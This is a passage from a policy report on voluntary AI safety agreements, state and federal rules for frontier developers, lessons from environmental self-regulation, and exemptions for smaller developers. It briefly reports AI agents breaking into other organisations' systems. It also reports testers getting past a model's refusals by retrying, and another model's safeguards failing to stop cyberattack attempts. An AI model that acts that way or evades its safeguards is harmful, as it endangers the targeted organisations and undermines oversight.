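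The submission gives SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, although Newsom had vetoed that bill more than five months earlier. It acknowledges in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the Commerce Department could not have granted the main reward by itself. The submission also doesn't specify how much a company would have to share to count as a participant, or whether it would keep its protection after failing a test.

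Start-ups could join the partnership, and Lehane also wanted a "sandbox" for them, which usually means a place to test products under relaxed rules. But the liability protections were for participating companies, and the submission did not propose an exemption for start-ups that stayed out or that the government had no time to deal with.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote made preemption by Congress look unlikely, which may be why OpenAI turned to California six weeks later. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Newsom, asked the state to consider a frontier developer compliant once it had signed the EU code or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had just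 announced that it would sign the code. Anthropic was the only other company to have announced a testing agreement with CAISI.

Read literally, the letter would reward a company just for signing. California would have to treat a company that signed the code and ignored it as compliant, even though European officials could pursue it. The CAISI agreements are secret, so Californians could not have checked whether they addressed the same issues as state law. No public information suggests that the agreements require a company to publish a safety framework or protect employees who report dangers. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the easiest regulator.

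Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, because some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He is probably right, and that would be a good reason for California to accept federal test results instead of running its own tests. But SB 53, the bill that became law that September, does not involve any state testing.

The letter is clearer about smaller developers than the March submission is. It asks California to exempt them from requirements that larger companies are "in a better position to bear", and to avoid liability rules that might drive them out of the state.

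### SB 53's clause on federal standards

SB 53 contains a much narrower version of what OpenAI wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on catastrophic risk if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. California deems the developer compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and failing to meet it violates state law.

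The clause covers only the law's incident reporting duties. Any frontier developer can use it without first persuading an agency to sign an agreement. It can also make a voluntary standard binding. Federal guidance usually carries no penalty, but a developer that chose to follow designated guidance would break California law if it then failed to do so.

The clause applies only if the federal government produces a suitable standard. As of early December 2026, the Office of Emergency Services does not seem to have designated one, so for now every frontier developer reports under California's rules.

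### California's approved auditors

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, began as a true safe harbour. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the 2025 version would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

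The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is instead "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have considered such an audit anyway, so the developer gains little. Under the law, no company has to hire an auditor to develop or release AI, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

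Under the law, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay one at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it can suspend or remove an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest.

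It is less clear which standards an audit must follow to count in court. An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a seven-member commission to write them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to identify existing standards with help from the working groups.

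The companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditing more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or have a financial interest that would compromise the audit. The legislature's summary mentions no legal relief for a company that passes an audit.

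### Federal attempts to override state laws

While California was reducing the reward for cooperation, the Trump administration was trying to free developers from state laws without asking them to cooperate in return. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

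None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC can invalidate state laws. The administration has still influenced some states. In February it sent Utah's Senate a letter opposing a frontier AI bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

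Congress considered a different exchange, in which developers would accept federal duties and escape state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and verification, and a clause restricting state laws for three years. According to Roll Call (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling".

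The two members then introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would leave other state laws in place, including those that protect children.

The federal duties would depend on a developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds two higher tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test:

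| Tier | Revenue over the past three years | AI development spending over the past three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

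A developer must pass both tests to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described the link to spending as a way to spare "smaller innovators" federal red tape.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override those that protect them less. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Neither version had become law by early December, so developers still had to follow the state laws.

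### Who could use the relief

Suppose a state requires every developer of a frontier model to write a safety framework, assess its risks and hire an auditor, at a cost of $2 million a year. One developer has yearly revenue of $20 billion and a testing agreement with CAISI. Another has yearly revenue of $40 million and no agreement. The state could exempt companies that have a federal agreement, small companies, both groups or neither.

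| Design of the state law | Cost to the large developer | Cost to the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| No relief and no exemption | $2 million (0.01% of revenue) | $2 million (5% of revenue) |
| Relief for a federal agreement only | Nothing | $2 million (5% of revenue) |
| Exemption for small developers only | $2 million (0.01% of revenue) | Nothing |
| Both | Nothing | Nothing |

If a law offers only relief, the small developer has duties that its much richer rival does not. It could ask CAISI for an agreement, but CAISI has announced agreements with only five companies, all large or owned by large ones. The small developer could meet every safety standard in the law and still get no relief because CAISI never replied.

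The EU code, the other option in OpenAI's letter, is easier to join. But a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the code's safety chapter would apply to it. The small developer would therefore be exchanging California's duties for European ones. This might suit a company that already sells in Europe, but one that sells only in the United States would gain little.

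An exemption for small developers removes the unfairness but leaves the law covering very few companies. If California had accepted both of OpenAI's requests, the law's duties would have applied only to large developers that had neither signed the EU code nor made a federal agreement, with Meta the clearest example. The safety of the other large developers' models would have depended on what their agreements required and how well they were enforced.

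SB 53 avoids most of this problem. It exempts smaller frontier developers from the heaviest duties, and its federal clause does not depend on an invitation. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also have helped the small developer by freeing it from the state's duties without requiring it to sign anything. Under Trahan's rewrite, both developers would still have to meet any state duties stricter than the federal ones.

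SB 813 is open to any developer that can pay an auditor, including small companies that might not attract an agency's attention. However, there may be few auditors to choose from. In a letter on AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and several technology groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". But a company that can't afford an audit loses little, because an audit now brings so little legal benefit.

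### Arguments for and against the exchange

Supporters want to avoid making developers prove the same thing to several authorities. A single set of tests would leave engineers more time to fix what the tests find. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses, some of which might withdraw from a state.

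The number of state bills exaggerates the problem. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, of which states enacted 131, or about 12%. Many state AI laws also don't address frontier safety. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

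A better argument for regulatory relief is that it gives companies a reason to cooperate. American officials spent months pressing Meta to share its models and had little to offer in return. An exemption from state audits might have persuaded Meta to sign an agreement. An agreement is also easier to update than a law when models develop a new ability.

That flexibility also makes the duties easy to weaken, especially when the terms are secret, as CAISI's are. If an agreement also brought relief from state law, a company would have even more reason to seek easy terms. The agency might accept them because it cannot see the company's models without its cooperation.

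Relief also depends on the agency having enough staff. California's Government Operations Agency expected an early version of the auditor register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Testing frontier models takes rarer skills than keeping a register. A later administration could cut CAISI's staff while its agreements stayed in force. Under a law like the one OpenAI proposed, the companies would then count as compliant even if nobody was testing their models.

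The advantage to established companies is harder to measure. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of new monitoring technology and internal reviews could create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI by slowing newer competitors. He was talking about stricter safety requirements in general, and an exemption for small developers would answer much of his objection. But a company that had just outgrown the exemption would face every duty in the law while competing with larger rivals that had signed their federal agreements years before.

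## The cases compared: who is covered and why companies join

Five invented developers show how differently the agreements and laws treat companies:

- A is an established American laboratory with $20 billion in yearly revenue. It trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it signs everything.
- B is a new American laboratory with $50 million in yearly revenue. It trained its best model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it signs nothing.
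- C is a Chinese developer of open-weight models with users in the EU. It trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it signed the Seoul commitments.
- D is a start-up that fine-tunes C's model, which means training the finished model further for a particular job. D uses 10^23 FLOP for this.
- E is a large software company that signs pledges but trains no frontier model.

The table treats all five companies as if they had existed since 2023, and A and E as if they had received the same invitations as similar companies. It leaves out bills that never became law.

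| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Yes | No | No | No | Signed, but five promises depend on its models |
| Bletchley statement (2023) | Named, with no firm duty | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes | No | Owes a safety framework | No | Owes a safety framework |
| CAISI testing agreements | Yes | No | No, but CAISI can download its models | No | No |
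| Cyber tests under the June 2026 order | If it asks and the NSA says the model qualifies | No | No | No | No |
| White House accord (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | Signed |
| EU code of practice | Yes | No | No | No | Signed |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties, if it offers the model in the EU | Systemic-risk duties | Usually none | None, unless it has a general-purpose model |
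| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports | Reports | No | No | Reports only if it owns a very large cluster |
| California's SB 53 | All duties | Lighter duties | No | No | No |
| New York and Illinois laws | Heaviest duties | Lighter duties at most | Probably not | No | No |

### Why E is on the lists and B is not

B has signed none of the eight voluntary schemes, though it has trained a model with twice the computation that American rules use to define the frontier. E has signed four and has no comparable model. The real lists of signatories show the same mismatch, since Adobe and Salesforce joined the White House commitments and xAI did not.

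E's promises depend on wording that few readers of a press release would notice. Under the July 2023 wording of the White House commitments, the five promises limited to powerful models would never apply to E. Under the September wording, E has promised to red-team even a modest chatbot if it is better than E's last one, while B has made no promise about a far more powerful model.

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. E is the most likely of the five to give this false impression unintentionally, because it can keep most of its promises by continuing what it already does.

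### Why the laws treat B, C and D so differently

B, like the San Francisco laboratory with $40 million in sales, has the same duties as A in Europe but only the lighter duties in California. B would need more than ten times its present revenue to reach California's upper tier.

C's training run was five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only half of California's threshold, so the European rules cover it and SB 53 does not. Publishing the weights does not exempt C, because the EU's open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Officials could try to enforce the rules by restricting the model's sale in the EU, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

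D is outside almost every scheme. Under the EU's guidelines, it would become a provider only if it used more than about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify C's model, which is a third of the computation used to train that model. D used 0.2% of that training computation. If D had instead adapted a small open model that took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the same work would equal half of the original computation, and D would take on a provider's basic duties. The rule can therefore cover a start-up that modifies a weak model but not a start-up that makes the same changes to a strong model.

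Biden's executive order might also have reached D if it had worked in biology, where the reporting threshold was just above 10^23 operations.

### What a company gains by signing

Signing costs the five companies very different amounts. California and the EU already require A to have a safety framework, so its similar promise at Seoul adds little cost. E has few models to test. B would have to hire people to write policies and run evaluations, with much less revenue to pay them. The companies that sign voluntary agreements can therefore be mostly those that already do the promised work or have little of it to do.

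The benefits of joining also differ. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2017) describes three ways companies can benefit from cooperating with environmental regulators: they can reduce their regulatory burden, develop new skills ahead of competitors, and show customers that they behave responsibly.

AI developers can expect similar benefits. A can tell business customers that a government institute has tested its models. It gets access to specialists with security clearances, who may find flaws that its own staff missed, as they did with ChatGPT Agent. It can also influence the rules, most directly under the 2026 accord, whose signatories write their own standards. B gets none of these benefits unless it joins.

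Departments within a company may want different things from an agreement. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) reviews research in which marketing and legal departments influenced the decision to join. A marketing department might want visibility, and a legal department might want better relations with regulators. Neither aim requires the company to pollute less. The evidence that joining benefits companies financially is mixed.

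A lower chance of regulation is a different kind of benefit, because companies that never signed share it. If one company's promises persuade legislators to drop a bill, companies that promised nothing escape the bill too. Economists call it free-riding when a company enjoys such a benefit without helping to provide it. Jennifer Nash makes the same point about trade associations, whose lobbying can help nonmembers.

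### How free-riding works

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show with a small example why some companies join anyway. Two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution. If a company emits *e* units, its profit in dollars is:

profit = 100 − (10 − *e*)²

Each company earns $100 if it does not cut its emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the companies do not do this voluntarily, the regulator will tax every unit at $4. Under the tax, each company would cut its emissions to 8 units, earn $96, pay $32 in tax and keep $64.

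If both companies join a voluntary agreement, they share the cuts equally and keep $96 each. If only one joins, it has to cut its emissions to 6 units to meet the target alone. It keeps $84, and the other keeps the full $100. In each cell of the table, company 1's profit comes first.

| | Company 2 joins | Company 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Company 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

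Full membership is unstable, because either company could raise its profit from $96 to $100 by leaving. But a company that expects the other to stay out would earn $84 by joining, compared with $64 under the tax. In the stable outcome, one company joins and the other free-rides. The industry still meets its target, but the cuts cost $16 in total, compared with $8 if the companies shared them.

A more demanding target can make the agreement collapse. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units, a company acting alone would keep only $36, the same as under the tax that this target requires. It has no reason to prefer joining, and both companies staying out is also a stable outcome.

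The companies also have to believe the threat. In the first example, the tax is certain if nobody joins. Suppose instead that the companies think there is a 40% chance of it. If both stay out, each earns $85.60 on average, slightly more than the $84 it would earn by joining alone. Neither joins unless it thinks the chance of the tax is above about 44%.

Dawson and Segerson extend the first example to an industry of many identical companies and again find that some join while others free-ride. Real companies differ in size, and Dawson and Segerson quote a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized companies when trade associations negotiated agreements. B's choice to sign nothing is therefore ordinary, and it need not mean that B cares less about safety than A does.

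### How a threatened law changes the bargain

Regulators and companies also bargain over what an agreement requires. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), the standard economic treatment, describes a regulator and a company negotiating how much pollution the company will cut. Both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree.

Suppose a law would make a company cut 100 tonnes of pollution at a cost of $10 million, or $100,000 a tonne. Under an agreement, the company could choose its own methods and make the cuts for $80,000 a tonne. If there is a 30% chance of the law, refusing to agree has an expected cost of $3 million. The company could cut 37.5 tonnes voluntarily for that money, so it will accept any agreement up to that amount. A regulator interested only in the size of the cut can expect 30 tonnes without a deal, so it will want at least that much.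 They should settle between 30 and 37.5 tonnes, depending on who bargains better.

If the chance of the law rises to 80%, the same calculation gives a range of 80 to 100 tonnes. The company would then accept cuts as large as the law would require, though the regulator might still accept smaller ones.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a related working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), reaches the same conclusion in general terms. With a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and a likelier law generally means larger pollution cuts. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can, but won't necessarily, achieve the level of cuts that is best for society. With several companies, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

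If the model holds for AI, developers would promise more when they expect legislation. The 2023 White House commitments partly fit this, since the government promised new laws when it announced the commitments. The 2026 accord is harder to explain. The companies accepted outside auditors, which the 2023 commitments did not include, even though the Trump administration had spent months trying to override state AI laws. The summer's break-ins may have made the companies expect stricter laws anyway, or they may have worried more about customers and lawsuits. AI safety also has no unit like a tonne of pollution, so nobody can measure how much stricter one agreement is than another.

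### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better evidence on what happens after companies join. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care.

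Every member of the association had to take part in the programme, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Members chose their own targets and reported on their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any member for falling short by the time of the best-known study of the programme, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

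King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business. This let them compare large companies with small ones, and members with non-members.

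The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the others. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. Members also polluted more than similar companies and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. A well-known company has more to lose when the industry's reputation falls, and a heavy polluter may want the protection that membership gives it from critics. (The 2020 review cites this study as evidence that companies known for good environmental performance are more likely to join, but the study found the reverse.)

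Members' emissions relative to similar plants improved more slowly than non-members', though the difference was small compared with the usual changes from year to year. In a separate comparison of the periods before and after the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, and found no significant effect either way. Few companies changed status, so this test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

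Members may have improved more slowly because membership relieved them of outside pressure. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have directed critics' attention to non-members, who then cleaned up faster. In that case Responsible Care did some good, mostly among companies that hadn't joined.

Non-members also seem to have benefited from the programme's reputation. Aragón-Correa and colleagues describe a later study by Barnett and King of share prices after chemical accidents. The study found that the programme reduced the harm to other companies in the industry, whether or not they had joined. This is close to the free-riding that the economic models predict.

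The industry later changed the programme. Its defenders pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. That is King's own account of his influence, but the reforms did address the main weakness he and Lenox had found.

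### The 33/50 programme and the wider evidence

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a different design in 1991. Its 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 named chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The targets were for pollution itself, and outsiders could use the Toxic Release Inventory to check whether they were met.

Aragón-Correa and colleagues judge that the 33/50 programme "appears to have been effective", a better verdict than they give most American voluntary schemes. But meeting the target does not prove that the programme caused the cuts, because companies might have made some of them anyway. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over a similar period, and many companies outside Responsible Care contributed to that decline.

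The EPA said that participation in the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get no relief from normal enforcement for joining and no special scrutiny for declining (Innes and Sam, 2008). A later EPA scheme, Performance Track, did offer rewards, such as less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits. Aragón-Correa and colleagues cite a comprehensive study that found no evidence that Performance Track participants performed better than other companies. Lawmakers who reward AI developers for signing agreements could likewise attract members without improving what they do.

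The EPA and industry groups started many such schemes. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* counts 42 federal schemes from 1988. Most are hard to judge because, as the 2020 review notes, voluntary programmes typically do not require companies to submit performance data.

That review covers research in leading management journals, and its tables list 22 studies of binding environmental rules and 18 of voluntary programmes. It concludes that binding rules usually have a strong positive effect on companies' environmental performance and that voluntary programmes alone are unlikely to improve it significantly. The most widely studied programme is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that more than 300,000 companies had adopted by 2018. An early study found that certified sites cut emissions slightly more than others, but most later research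 found that they did no better or did worse.

Companies that join early often improve, while late joiners tend to care more about looking legitimate. The White House commitments show the same pattern, with the July signatories scoring well above the September ones. But the review suggests that the early joiners' progress came from what they were already doing, and Wang and colleagues suspect the same of the AI companies.

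The review treats binding rules as only a partial answer. Regulators often lack the staff to enforce them, and the median EPA fine in 2008 was only $2,300. The few studies that looked at both kinds of pressure together found that voluntary programmes work better alongside binding rules. Segerson (2018) notes in her own review that some scholars consider voluntary approaches most effective when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

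### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier developers share a reputation much as chemical companies did after Bhopal. When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the Federal Trade Commission investigated several AI companies. A large developer such as A therefore has a reason to help raise standards across the industry even if others free-ride. Like Responsible Care, the Seoul commitments let each company set its own limits and do not require outsiders to check whether it keeps to them.

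Chemical companies had less choice about joining, however, because they had to accept Responsible Care to stay in their trade association. Officials chose which AI developers to invite to the White House. King and Lenox's finding that heavy polluters were more likely to join may therefore be of little use in predicting which AI developers will sign.

Responsible Care began with about 130 members in the study's sample of chemical companies, while the United States has perhaps five to ten frontier developers. In a group that small, everyone can see which companies haven't joined, and each company bears more of the damage when the industry's reputation suffers.

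The nuclear industry may be a closer match on this point. King and Lenox cite research that found its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and a government regulator could punish those that ignored it. Twice the institute gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But regulation also limited competition between nuclear companies. Frontier developers compete intensely, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

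Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies today. Factories report their toxic releases whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme, so the researchers could compare members with non-members before and after the programme began. AI developers publish no common measure of danger, so Wang and colleagues had to score the documents that companies chose to release. The harms that worry governments most are also rare. King and Lenox chose to study routine emissions partly because accidents happen too rarely to reveal much about a company.

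The largest difference is that AI developers cannot make up for a free-rider. In Dawson and Segerson's example, one company can do so by cutting its own pollution further, because only the total matters. But if B releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, A cannot undo the harm by having tested its own model twice as thoroughly. A could help by sharing what it has learned about the danger, but the White House signatories promised to share such information with one another and with governments, not with companies like B that did not sign.

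## Whether smaller developers should be left out

Leaving smaller developers out of a rule is safe only while their models cannot do much damage. "Smaller" can mean having less revenue or using less computation for training. The two often go together, but not always. Alibaba is an enormous company, and an open-weight model it released in July 2025 used about half the training computation set as the EU's threshold.

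### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption expect severe dangers to appear first in the most capable models, which few companies can afford to build. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

In cybersecurity, the most dangerous abilities have appeared first at large companies. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, have led its cyber tests since the tests began in 2023. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had observed.

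Rules also cost a small company more relative to its income, but reliable public estimates for frontier developers are hard to find. The Commerce Department's draft reporting rule implied 333 hours of work a year for each company. That is roughly two months' work for one person, which even a laboratory with 20 employees could manage. Specialist tests, tight security and an outside auditor would cost far more, so cost is a much stronger argument against audits than against reporting.

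Heavy rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate to slow development. Days later, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq reports. Ferguson, who was giving his personal opinion, also accused companies of seeking "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

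Ferguson was talking about regulation combined with permission to coordinate, not where a law should set its threshold. His concern about barriers still favours an exemption, because a rule is less likely to keep newcomers out if they do not have to follow it.

An exempt developer would still have to obey general law. Former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws were enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". But regulators usually apply such laws after a product has caused harm, which is too late if the harm is a biological attack.

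### How far behind the other developers are

Other developers may not stay far behind for long. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On its index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks.

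UK AISI found a similar lag in 2026 when it gave models five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. Its developer, Zhipu, is one of the Seoul signatories that have published no safety framework. In another test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

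Those results came from only two open-weight models, and the closed models they matched were older than the ones that made the big jumps in April. The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not match those jumps either. The British and American institutes tested it in July, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

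The institutes also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome was an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. The strongest models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

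The lag therefore varies with the test and with how recently the leaders jumped ahead. Even seven months is short compared with the time lawmaking takes. New York's RAISE Act, for example, will take effect about 18 months after the legislature first passed it.

UK AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Exempting smaller developers is easier to justify if defenders use the time well. But that time ends permanently once an open-weight model catches up, and that model's safeguards may be weak to begin with. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

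A model can be dangerous without matching the leading models. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in one of its ten attempts.

These tests are better evidence about open-weight models than about small companies. The leading open-weight developers include large or well-funded Chinese companies, and a typical start-up may be much further behind. Still, several of these developers are outside most of the voluntary agreements, and some of their models fall below the legal compute thresholds.

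### How a model below a threshold can match one above it

Training compute has become a poor predictor of which models are most capable. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability index, where a higher score means a more capable model.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
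| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 was trained with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. It roughly matched Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 as speculative, and the scores have wide margins of error, so the exact ratio means little. But the EU's compute threshold would cover GPT-4 and not Kimi K2.5, although Kimi K2.5 is clearly more capable.

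Better training methods explain part of this, because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Developers can also use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A student with 30 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

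Training the student model takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the teacher. Generating the teacher's answers adds little to this. If the teacher has 200 billion active parameters and writes 100 billion tokens, at about two operations per active parameter for each token, that adds only about 4 × 10^22 operations.

Distillation may not copy every ability equally well. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in cybersecurity. One possible reason is that a student model is trained only on the answers it receives, and closed developers block many requests for help with hacking.

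Fine-tuning can also raise a model's ability with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite research in which fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run raised performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations and not improved afterwards. Larger models can benefit from the same improvements, so the smaller model may not overtake them, but it can still reach an ability that legislators expected to find only above the threshold.

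Users can also give a model more computation while it works on an answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Repeated attempts also help when it is easy to tell whether one has worked. If Kimi K3 succeeds at the simulated attack one time in ten, running it ten times gives about a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert defenders, who were absent from the simulation.

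### Compute as a filter

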